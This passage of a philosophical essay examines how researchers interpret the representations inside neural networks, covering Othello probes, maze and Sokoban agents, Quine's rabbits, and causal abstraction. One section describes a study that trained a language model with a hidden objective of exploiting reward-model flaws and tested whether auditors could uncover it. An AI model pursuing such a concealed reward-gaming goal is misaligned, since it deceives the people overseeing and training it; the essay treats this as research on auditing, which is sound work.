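None of this shows which number each symbol stands for. Suppose an interpreter doubles every number, again keeping only the remainder after division by 59. Then 8 + 6 = 14 becomes 16 + 12 = 28, and 50 + 20 = 11 becomes 41 + 40 = 22. Every correct sum turns into another correct sum, so a reading on which the symbol for 8 stands for 16 fits all the network's answers. It also fits the activations, since the circles have different spacings and none marks a particular symbol as the number one. Any multiplier from 2 to 58 works too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues multiply the inputs in this way to line up groups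 of neurons that use different circles. The symbol for 8 means eight only because the researchers decided so when they prepared the training data.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, one playing black and the other white. When a player traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she turns them over to her colour, so a disc may change colour many times. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a network that learned to predict legal moves only from lists of moves, such as "E3", without being given the rules or shown a board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the network again and found that its predicted move was legal in 99.94% of 58,992 positions.

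*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) considers two explanations, both consistent with the network's predictions of legal moves. The network might rely on surface patterns in the lists of moves, or it might keep a record of the board and update it after each move.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Their nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, were right 88% to 98% of the time, and linear ones 76% to 79%. They then altered the activations, for example until the probe read a white disc on a square where it had read a black one. When the network continued, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Surface patterns in the list of moves can't easily explain this, because the list had not changed.

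The gap between the two kinds of probe caused some concern because a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board state from a record of the moves, in which case the network needn't have done so (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A follow-up by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely removed this concern by changing the labels. Linear probes worked well once the researchers labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Edits along the directions these probes found also changed the predicted moves.

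The new labels suit the game better because legal moves depend on whose discs are where, and the same rule applies to both players. A disc labelled "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's, so finding its colour also requires knowing whose turn it is. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the colour, so a linear probe for "black" was bound to perform poorly.

Much of even a good probe's accuracy may come from easy cases. Apart from the four squares in the centre, a square on which nobody has played is always empty, and a network could record that without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with predictions from summaries of the move list that ignore flips. The fullest summary gives the board as it would look if players never turned a disc over, so a probe can beat it only if the network tracks flips. On this test, the evidence that the network tracks the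 board is strongest when squares are labelled "mine" and "yours".

Other work has repeated or extended the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching what they learned to the board without labelled examples. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies networks that hold more than one model of a game, edits the board by adding five times the probe's direction to the activations at all eight layers. It notes that this edit may be stronger than necessary. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) discusses why editing a single layer may not be enough. Several layers seem to fill in the board while others already read from it, so a researcher who can read the board at one layer may still have to change it at several.

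These experiments are strong evidence against the surface-pattern reading. They also gave researchers a reason to prefer one label to another, which the relabelled rabbit probe could not do. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs, but the later probes and edits showed that "mine" and "yours" describe the network's states better. Grzankowski compares this with the long debate over whether a state in a toad's brain represents flies, shadows or food, which biologists have narrowed with increasingly specific experiments.

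But researchers chose the word "mine". The network predicts both players' moves and has no side of its own, so "belongs to whoever moves next" would be more accurate. People also named the squares. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists the convention that pairs each move symbol with a particular square as one of its assumptions.

An interpreter can change that convention by turning the board through 180 degrees. The four discs in the centre look the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game, with E3 and D6 swapped. A reading on which "E3" refers to D6, and every other square's name refers to the square it swaps with, therefore fits all the network's predictions. One researcher can label a probe "my disc is on E3" and another can label the same probe "my disc is on D6", and their edits will have the same effects. Grzankowski also asks how a network with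 no connection to any physical board could represent one, and suggests that it may represent something abstract instead.

### Existence, role and content

A researcher who claims to have found a state in a network may mean that it exists, that it has a certain role, or that it has a certain content. To show that the state exists, she has to find activations that vary with a feature she has chosen, as Li's group did with their probes. To show its role, she has to change those activations and observe the effect, as they did when they edited the board. To show its content, she has to show that the state is about this feature rather than another that accompanies it, which the finding about "mine" and "black" partly did.

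A state can exist without having any role, or have a clear role and an uncertain content, like the coffee drinker's slots.

Grzankowski gives an example in which content matters a great deal. Suppose two networks decide on mortgages, and neither ever approves a Hispanic applicant. One represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The other responds to a combination of irrelevant facts that happens to be true of all the Hispanic applicants and nobody else. He argues that both networks are unacceptable but only the first is racist, and that we could tell which is which by inspecting them.

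He may be right, but a probe alone can't show it. If the two features occur together in every application, the probes for them will be identical, as they were for rabbits and rabbit parts. The researcher has to invent applicants who have one feature without the other and see which ones activate the state. She could also do this from outside, by watching the decisions, but looking inside helps her choose which applicants to invent, because she can trace which parts of the application feed into the state. If even an invented applicant can't have one feature without the other, this method won't distinguish them.

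### Looking for goals

Researchers have found it harder to probe for goals, because they have no source of labels comparable to the rules of Othello, a limit that Chalmers also notes. They have instead looked for states connected with goals, such as the location of a target or the steps of a plan.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through pictures of mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so a mouse that wanted the cheese and one that wanted the corner would have behaved alike. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This ruled out the reading that it wanted only one of them.

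The group found eleven channels in the network that track where the cheese is. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. By editing these channels, the group could partly control where the mouse went without moving the cheese in the picture. This shows that the network has states that track the cheese and affect where the mouse goes, which counts against the idea that it only matches the layout of the walls to a habitual route.

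The researchers used the cheese's known location to pick out the channels. If the channels mean "the cheese is here", the edit gave the mouse a false belief, and the mouse went to the wrong place to get what it had always wanted. If they mean "go here", the edit gave the mouse a new goal. Both descriptions predict the same path through the maze. The edit also doesn't rule out the perverse reading, on which the mouse hates cheese and always chooses the worst way to avoid it.

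In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The designers hadn't built in any procedure for working out the consequences of moves, so the network might have learned either to plan or to react to each position as it came.

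The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction the player would next enter it from and which direction a box would next leave it in. The probes could read a whole route from the activations before the network carried it out. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the network tended to follow that one. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the network began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved.

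These results are strong evidence that the network does more than react. The group also had better labels for plans than anyone has for wants, because it took them from what the network went on to do. Later moves can be used to confirm a plan, much as weather records can be used to confirm a belief about rain. The edits support calling the states plans, since a forecast of the next moves wouldn't have to influence them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result for a language model, which represents a goal state in advance and uses it to shape the output leading up to it.

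But a plan doesn't show what the planner ultimately wants. A person may plan to push a box onto a marked square because she wants it there, because someone pays her to do it, or because she has mistaken the square for another one. The Sokoban experiments establish that the network has plans and acts on them, and they reveal much of what the plans contain, but they don't show what the network is pursuing when it carries them out.

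Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) approached ultimate goals more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a language model to have one. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Marks and colleagues taught their model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than a set of unconnected habits.

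The evidence for that general aim came from the model's behaviour. To test whether outsiders could discover the aim, the researchers asked four teams to investigate the model without saying how they had trained it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing the aim, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a very large set. Researchers usually label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its activations or training data, failed.

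This is probably the best evidence so far that internal access can help someone find a goal they didn't know about in advance. But the successful teams also had the training data, so we can't tell from their success how much the activations contributed on their own. A feature that is active both in documents about flawed reward models and while the model writes a recipe shows that a relevant state exists. A further intervention is needed to show that the model adds chocolate to the recipe because of that state. People label the feature by interpreting the texts that activate it, and those texts get their meaning from how people use words.

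The content of the goal is also less certain than its label suggests. The model may want high scores from reward models, or it may want to behave as it has learned that models trained this way behave, and expect them to exploit the flaws. An auditor could try to separate these readings by convincing the model that the flaws remained but other models had stopped exploiting them. The model would keep adding chocolate if the first reading were right and stop if the second were.

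## Can the structure of a network's states pick out one reading on its own?

The Othello researchers chose what to call each square, and the auditors who searched for a hidden objective chose labels for the features they found. An interpreter would have no such choice if the relations among a network's states were so irregular that only one set of labels fitted them.

### A table of distances with the names missing

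Suppose someone finds a table of distances between three cities labelled X, Y and Z. X and Y are about 340 kilometres apart, Y and Z 1,050, and X and Z 1,260. She knows that the cities are London, Paris and Madrid, but not which is which, so she can assign the names in six ways. Her atlas gives the same three distances for London to Paris, Paris to Madrid, and London to Madrid, respectively. The table therefore matches the atlas only if X is London, Y is Paris and Z is Madrid.

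If Madrid were equally far from London and Paris, she could swap X and Y without changing any entry in the table, so two assignments would fit. If all three distances were equal, all six assignments would fit.

Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a symmetry. It can move the items in a structure but preserves every relation between them, and leaving everything in place counts as one. If an unlabelled structure matches a labelled one in at least one way, there are exactly as many matches as the unlabelled structure has symmetries. This is because applying a symmetry to the unlabelled structure and then following a match gives a match, while following one match to the labelled structure and any other match back gives a symmetry. The match is therefore unique only if the structure's sole symmetry is the one that leaves everything in place.

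Addition modulo 59 has 58 symmetries, one for each multiplier from 1 to 58. The rules and starting position of Othello have four: a half turn, a reflection in each diagonal, and leaving the board unchanged.

One might expect the permutation argument to fail for almost all networks when it is applied to tables of measured similarities, because few networks will have two similarities that are exactly equal. If no two entries in a table are equal, any rearrangement that preserves them must keep every pair of items in place. With three or more items, this keeps every item in place too.

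The structure of a network's states doesn't pick out one reading on its own, even if the network is asymmetrical, because the argument never required symmetry. The tea reading left the coffee drinker's numbers in place and changed only what they stood for. An interpreter won't notice a swap of contents that preserves every relation she holds fixed, and this interpreter had nothing like an atlas to fix the relations between the slots and the drinks.

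### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. He thought we can know how the events that cause our perceptions are related to one another, but not what those events or relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all.

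Newman's reason was that, given enough objects, we can define a relation on them with any structure we like. To a logician, a relation between two things is a list of pairs. The list (Moon, teaspoon), (teaspoon, seven), (Moon, seven) puts the Moon, a teaspoon and the number seven in an order with the same structure as Ann, Ben and Cal in order of height. So if we say that three things stand in *some* relation with that structure, we say only that there are three of them. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

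The swapped reading of "is taller than" used a list of this kind. Its pairs don't match people's heights, but they have the same structure as the pairs that do. An interpreter who already knows that the phrase is about height can reject the swap, but she didn't get that knowledge from the structure.

Newman's objection is weaker against claims about the inside of a network. A researcher can measure the weights, the similarities between states and the effects of one state on another, so she can't define these relations as she pleases. The objection returns when she says what the states are about. If X, Y and Z were three states of a network, any three things in the world would match them under some relation or other. She used the distances in her atlas for the cities because the table was labelled as a list of distances, but for a network she needs a reason to think that similarity between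 states corresponds to distance, resemblance in shape or some other particular relation.

### White rabbits and brown ones

Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that the way speakers build sentences out of words counts against Quine's claim that a word we translate as "rabbit" could equally refer to rabbit parts. Calvo Garzon sets out this argument and defends Quine against it in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999).

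Suppose the speakers also have a word for white, and assent to "white gavagai" only when they see a white rabbit. They would dissent if several brown rabbits sat so that their white tails formed one continuous white patch, so it isn't enough that something white overlaps with something rabbity. Evans concluded that the white has to be spread over something with the boundaries of a single rabbit. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, the speakers should assent to "white gavagai" on seeing a brown rabbit with one white leg, because the leg is a white rabbit part, but they don't.

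Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can also change the translation of the word for "white". If that word means "part of a white thing", the white leg causes trouble again, since its claw is both a rabbit part and part of a white thing. Under Hookway's two-clause rule, which Calvo Garzon corrects slightly, the word applies to parts of white rabbits when it appears next to "gavagai" and to white things everywhere else. This rule gives the right predictions, but the only reason to propose it is to save the "rabbit part" translation.

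Evans later gave a reason for counting such a rule against a theory. He proposed in 1981 that a theory of a speaker's language should have the same structure as whatever causes her to understand it. His example was a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred simple sentences. One theory has a hundred rules, each stating the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 rules: one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both give every sentence the same meaning. Suppose the speaker has a stroke and no longer understands the sentence "Fa". If she still understands the other 99, the theory with a hundred rules describes her better. If she has lost exactly the 19 sentences that contain "F" or "a", the theory with 21 rules describes her better.

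A researcher could test Hookway's rule in a similar way, because it predicts that a speaker has two separate abilities with the word "white". She could disable whatever state a network uses for "white" in "white rabbit" and check whether the network can still handle "white paper". If it can't, she has evidence against Hookway's reading that she might never have found in the network's ordinary behaviour.

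Calvo Garzon replied by looking for a rival reading that needs no extra clause. On his reading, "gavagai" applies to any undetached portion that makes up 99% of a rabbit, including 99% of its surface, and "white" just means white. A brown rabbit with a white leg contains no white portion of that size, so the speakers should dissent, as they do. His theory has one rule for each word and derives the meaning of each sentence by the same steps as the ordinary theory. Strokes and experiments of Evans's kind can't distinguish the two theories.

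Quine's proxy functions also pass this test. Suppose "gavagai" applies to the proxies of rabbits and "white" to the proxies of white things. No two objects share a proxy, so anything that is both a rabbit's proxy and a white thing's proxy must be the proxy of a white rabbit. Each word again needs only one rule. Evans's argument works against ordinary rabbit parts because one rabbit has many parts, in different colours, so replacing rabbits with their parts isn't one to one.

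### Is the thought of a rabbit simpler?

The philosopher Crispin Wright objected in 1997 that the rival readings attribute more complicated concepts to speakers. He argued that a person needs the concept of a rabbit to think of an undetached rabbit part, but can think of rabbits without the concept of an undetached rabbit part. If an interpreter ought to attribute the simplest adequate set of concepts, then "gavagai" means rabbit. The argument also applies to 99% portions.

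Calvo Garzon thought the success of Wright's argument depends on how minds store concepts. According to Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis, people think in inner symbols that combine much as words do, and the same symbol can occur in many different thoughts. A thought about 99% of a rabbit would then contain the symbol for a rabbit and several others, so Wright could say that it was literally more complex than a thought about a rabbit.

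The thesis contrasts this with a recurrent network, which takes in its own previous internal state along with each new word. The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman trained such a network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences he had generated from eight nouns, twelve verbs, "who" and a full stop. It learned to continue "boy who boys chase" with "chases" and "boys who boys chase" with "chase", so it must have kept track of whether the first noun was singular while it processed the words in between. Its activations for a noun varied with the noun's place in the sentence. Calvo Garzon inferred that such a network would have a cluster of similar states for "rabbit", one for each context, and no single state that recurs inside more complicated thoughts. If so, the thought of a 99% portion doesn't contain the thought of a rabbit, and Wright's argument fails.

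More recent evidence suggests that networks do reuse parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of representing order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. A network can avoid this by combining each item with its position before adding. For example, if the letters A and C have the codes 1 and 3, and the first and second positions have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3).

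For longer codes, every number in the item's code multiplies every number in the position's code, and a further transformation may stretch and rotate the result until no person could see any order in it. McCoy and colleagues write the whole encoding as

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is the code for an item, *r*ᵢ is the code for its position, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* carry out the transformation.

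They fitted this formula to small networks of four designs, including a recurrent one, that had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. They then substituted the formula's output for the networks' own activations. When the formula used positions counted from both ends of the list, the networks' average accuracy stayed at 97% or higher in every case. This success depended on what the researchers put into the formula. A version that ignored position failed on all three tasks and did well only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need to remember the original order.

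The researchers also used the formula to edit the activations of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" describing the tourists and added the code for "polite" describing the economists. The model then usually answered as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time.

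In the test that bears most directly on Calvo Garzon's argument, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the small networks without showing it certain combinations, such as C in third place. The formula still predicted the encodings of lists with those combinations much better than chance in nearly every setting. It could hardly have done so unless the networks built "C in third place" out of a part for C and a part for third place, both of which they also used elsewhere. A letter's activations do change with its position, as those for Elman's nouns did, but they change systematically enough for the same part for the letter to recur across positions.

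Wright's comparison may therefore apply to networks after all, though McCoy and colleagues had to choose the items and positions before fitting. They don't claim to have found the one scheme that a network uses. In the recurrent networks that reversed lists, positions counted from the right fitted nearly as well as positions counted from both ends. A richer scheme can always fit whatever a simpler one fits, so a good fit doesn't show that the network records everything in the scheme.

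Wright's argument has another problem, which no discovery about storage would remove. Suppose a speaker has a short inner symbol, G, that she uses whenever she says "gavagai". English needs a long phrase for 99% of a rabbit, but G is equally short whether it means that portion or the whole rabbit. A language with a single word for the portion might need a phrase for the whole animal, such as "what a gavagai is nearly all of". To exclude the rival reading, Wright would have to show that any thinker, whatever its inner symbols, must be able to think of rabbits before it can think of the portions.

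### Ten shuffled neurons

If a network is hard to interpret alone, a researcher might compare it with one she already understands. Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell developed a way to do this in the late 1990s, and their method resembles comparing the city table with the atlas. They measured the distances between a network's activations for different inputs, did the same for a second network, and checked how well the two sets of distances agreed. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that such comparisons could provide an objective standard for translating between minds.

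Calvo Garzon answered with a thought experiment about four networks. One learns sentences in the speakers' language, and the others learn translations of them into ordinary English, into English about 99% portions, and into an English that follows Hookway's rule. He predicted that the last would match the speakers' network badly, because "white" behaves differently next to "rabbit" than next to "cat". The other two should match it equally well, because in each of them "white" is related to "rabbit" in the same way as to "cat". Churchland suggested that a network trained on the longer phrases would show extra detail. Calvo Garzon didn't train the networks, but if someone did, on so few sentences, that seems likely. He replied that in a full language both networks would have learned all the same words, including "undetached" and "99%".

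Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained networks to find out whether relations among neurons reveal what each neuron stands for. The networks classified images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Each had 784 inputs, one per pixel, two middle layers of 50 neurons each, and ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig trained a thousand networks in the ordinary way and another thousand with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, in this case a fifth of those in the middle layers. A further thousand had no training.

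The test was to shuffle a network's output neurons and work out which belonged to which digit. Each output neuron has 50 weights, which determine how strongly it responds to each neuron in the layer before. Lässig compared the weights of two neurons, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity,

*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ten neurons give a ten-by-ten table with 45 different pairs. The experiment therefore used the weights and not the activations, though Lässig expects the two to be closely connected in such simple networks.

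Lässig made an atlas for this table by averaging the tables of five networks whose output neurons had known labels. For each of ten other networks, a program tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orders of the neurons and kept the one whose table was closest to the average by Euclidean distance. Lässig also trained a decoder network to name a neuron's digit from the table of similarities.

| How the networks were trained | Neurons identified by searching all orders | Neurons identified by the decoder |
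|---|---|---|
| with dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| in the ordinary way | 38% | about 25% |
| not at all | 12% | about 10% |

Guessing would identify 10%. The networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits almost equally well, so nobody could have predicted this difference from their accuracy.

With dropout, the correct order fitted the average table far better than any other order, but without it, many wrong orders fitted almost as well. The networks trained without dropout probably had no exact symmetries, but they had near-symmetries, and ordinary variation between training runs was enough to make the correct order unidentifiable.

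Lässig then repeated the search with only some of the output neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons it identified 50%, the same as guessing, and its advantage over guessing grew with every neuron added. It couldn't have beaten guessing with two, because two neurons have only one similarity between them, and swapping the neurons doesn't change it. The decoder also did much worse when Lässig gave it only the similarities between one neuron and the other nine, without those among the nine, so identifying a neuron depended on the whole pattern of similarities.

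The search worked well even when the average table came from a network with a different number of neurons in its middle layers. If separately trained networks generally arrive at similar representations, researchers might be able to extend the method to much larger networks.

In a second experiment, the decoder used an input neuron's connections to predict how far its pixel was from the centre of the picture. Its predictions accounted for 84% of the variation in distance in networks trained in the ordinary way and 70% in those trained with dropout. This is impressive, since the networks weren't given any information about how the pixels were arranged. But turning the picture upside down or mirroring it doesn't change a pixel's distance from the centre, so the result doesn't show that the connections distinguish left from right or top from bottom.

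Lässig measures ambiguity as H(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains for someone who knows the representation *R*. The ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when ten digits are equally likely, and zero when one digit is certain. The output neurons of the dropout networks have no ambiguity by this measure. But Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measured the uncertainty for someone who also knows the context, including that the network classifies digits.

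More importantly, the context includes five networks with known labels. Suppose a researcher swapped the labels "3" and "8" on all five. In every dropout network, the search would then label the neuron that responds to threes "8", and its results would still match the researcher's labels every time. The same would be true if she replaced the ten digits with unrelated words, such as the names of drinks. The method transfers labels from one network to another, so it depends on somebody having labelled the first.

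Lässig considers the objection that a decoder imposes an interpretation from outside, and replies that these methods discover a structure the networks already have. The reply is right about the structure, since exchanging the labels on one network but not the others would have produced an obvious mismatch, a kind of evidence the coffee drinker's interpreter lacked. But exchanging the labels on every network at once would leave no mismatch. Lässig hopes that a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, could one day work without being told the context, but that decoder would also have learned from labelled networks.

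A researcher could avoid labelled networks by comparing the table with the digits themselves. Lässig suggests that dropout gives similar weights to the output neurons of digits that share features, so the neurons for 4 and 9 might have similar weights because the digits look alike. She could measure how similar the pictures of each pair of digits are and use that as her atlas. This would answer Newman's objection if she had independent grounds for thinking that similar weights correspond to similar shapes. With MNIST she does, because she knows that the network's inputs are pictures.

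It is harder to think of an atlas for wants. An interpreter could transfer the label "wants coffee" from one network to another only if she already knew what the first network wanted. Without such a network, she would need to know how wanting coffee relates to wanting tea or wanting rest, in enough detail that only one assignment of labels fitted. She would also need to know which relation inside the network was supposed to match the relation between wants.

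### Matching messages by what prompts them

Situations in the world can also provide the labels. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of artificial agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the cars were reporting their positions or only announcing when they entered a crossing, and there was no bilingual speaker to ask.

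The researchers recorded people playing the same games and sending each other messages in English. They then paired each of the agents' messages with the English phrase that would lead a listener to the most similar beliefs about the speaker's situation. A message *z* gives the listener a probability for each situation *x* the speaker might be in, *p*(*x*|*z*), and a phrase *z*′ gives another set, *p*(*x*|*z*′). The difference between them is

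Σ *p*(*x*|*z*) log [*p*(*x*|*z*) / *p*(*x*|*z*′)],

which is zero if the two sets are the same. The full method also takes account of what the listener can see for herself, and averages over the contexts in which the message and the phrase occur.

Andreas and colleagues illustrate their choice with a game about three shapes, one with few sides and two with many. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many". Either word could be used to translate "hexagon". A listener who hears "hexagon" gives that shape a probability of 1, and one who hears "many" gives it 1/2, so their beliefs differ by log₂ (1 / ½) = 1 bit. A listener who hears "few" gives it a probability of 0, which makes the difference infinite, so "many" is the better translation.

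But suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", and the hexagon and the shape with few sides are both large. Then "few" leads her to pull the right lever, but "many" may not. Andreas and colleagues preferred "many" because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what the agents were communicating. They also proved that in a simplified game this can't reduce the players' reward much. If the average difference is at most *D*, measured in natural logarithms, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the players' expected reward falls by at most √(2*D*).

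In the driving game, the researchers tested the translations by asking which of two situations a speaker had been in. A model of a human listener chose correctly 57% of the time from the agents' translated messages. When the researchers instead translated each message into the phrase people were most likely to use in the same situations, the model chose correctly 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The agents chose correctly 61% of the time from translated human messages and 85% from one another's messages. The method did better in simpler games about naming colours and identifying birds.

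The situations in the game served as anchors for these translations, as the coffee in the cup did for the drinker, so the translations didn't depend on a network that somebody had already interpreted. Swapping "entering the crossing" and "leaving the crossing" would have shown up at once. The method is close to Quine's comparison of stimulus meanings, with probabilities in place of assent and dissent. Like Quine's, it can't choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", because phrases that apply in exactly the same situations score equally well.

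For the cars, the limit matters most when a message might express a want. Suppose one car always sends the same list of numbers just before it enters the crossing. "I am going in" would be a good translation, and so would "Let me go first", if people use both phrases at that moment. The first reports what the car is about to do, and the second asks for something. The other car's response wouldn't tell us which translation is right either, since it would wait either way.

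## Can a flexible enough mapping find any algorithm in any network?

The coffee drinker's interpreter couldn't tell whether slot 1 held the value of coffee or of tea, but she didn't doubt that the network multiplied values by probabilities and added the results. Some philosophers have argued that she couldn't be sure of that either. To find a calculation in a physical system, an interpreter has to pair the system's states with the steps of the calculation. If she can choose any pairing, she can find almost any calculation in almost any object. A record of the network's activations is then just more data for her to interpret.

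### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings act on, such as a rock lying in the sun, and a finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock that is warming slightly is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can name its conditions in those four seconds r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define "A" for the rock as being in r1 or r3, and "B" as being in r2 or r4, then the rock also goes through A, B, A, B, and each of its conditions causes the next. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

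Searle claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded in The New York Review of Books that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". On this view, an object counts as a computer only because somebody describes it as one, not because of its physical properties.

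In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam's proof fails because its standard for implementing a computation is too low. The definitions of "A" and "B" cover only the four conditions that the rock was in. The automaton's rules also determine what it would have done if it had started in B, but the definitions don't specify what the rock would have done if a cloud had covered the sun. Chalmers required the pairing to hold even for states that the system could have been in but wasn't, and the parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the system. A pocket calculator meets both requirements. Unlike the rock, it has parts that correspond to digits, and changing one digit in its memory changes the result according to the rules of arithmetic.

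Not all defenders of Putnam's conclusion accepted this. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argued for a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same states as an automaton does on one particular run. That doesn't help someone who wants to know how a network would respond to an input it hasn't received yet. Shagrir made a more troubling point for them, that Chalmers's theory and its competitors still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but they don't guarantee that a system meeting them implements only one algorithm.

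### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers can return a network to an earlier state and change one part of it, which nobody can do with a rock. This lets them test whether a pairing holds for states that the network was never in. The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents it as an exact version of Chalmers's idea.

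They explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and should answer yes if the shapes match within both pairs or differ within both, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, but no for two circles followed by a square and a triangle. A researcher can study how a network does this task.

1. She proposes an algorithm. In this case, a variable B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair does, and the output is yes if B1 and B2 agree.
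2. She chooses an alignment map, a function that pairs the network's activations with the algorithm's variables.
3. She runs the network on a star and a moon followed by two squares, and saves the activations that the map assigns to B1. She then runs it on two circles followed by two squares, overwrites the same activations with the saved ones, and lets the network finish.
4. She makes the same change in the algorithm. B1 is now "different" and B2 is still "same", so the algorithm's output is no. If the network's output is also no, the test counts as a success.
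5. She repeats this with many other pairs of inputs. The proportion of successes is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Since the task has two possible answers, a score near 50% is no better than guessing.

If the algorithm fits the network perfectly, every change *i* that the researcher can translate satisfies

τ(Run(network after *i*)) = Run(algorithm after ω(*i*)),

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. It then makes no difference whether she changes the network and translates the result, or translates the change and runs the algorithm.

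The choice of alignment map matters most here. The simplest map assigns certain neurons to B1 and others to B2, but a network may spread both variables over the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations 5 and 3, and the network stores B1 in their sum, 8, and B2 in their difference, 2. To replace B1 with a value of 10 from another run and leave B2 unchanged, a researcher has to set the neurons to 6 and 4. A map that uses only weighted sums like these is linear. Geiger's group had earlier found that no sets of neurons matched B1 and B2 in a network trained on the shapes task, but a rotation, which is a linear map, revealed both.

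Researchers usually train the map instead of working it out by hand. They adjust it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, then score it on examples they held back. This means searching for the map that makes their proposed algorithm look best, and a more flexible kind of map gives them more candidates to choose from.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

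- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
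- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. They admit that the third can fail in theory, but cite evidence that it usually holds for language models.

In the proof, no two inputs produce the same activations, so the activations at each layer identify the input. The map can turn these activations into a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole input. To read B1 from its number, the researcher looks up the input that number belongs to and works out whether the first pair of shapes matched.

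She still has to deal with the swaps, which combine the B1 number from one input with the remaining numbers from another. No ordinary input produces such a combination, so she is free to decide which activations it corresponds to. She works out what the algorithm would answer and chooses activations that make the network give that answer. She can't run out of activations, because the combinations can be put in a list, whereas the activations that produce any given answer are too numerous for any list.

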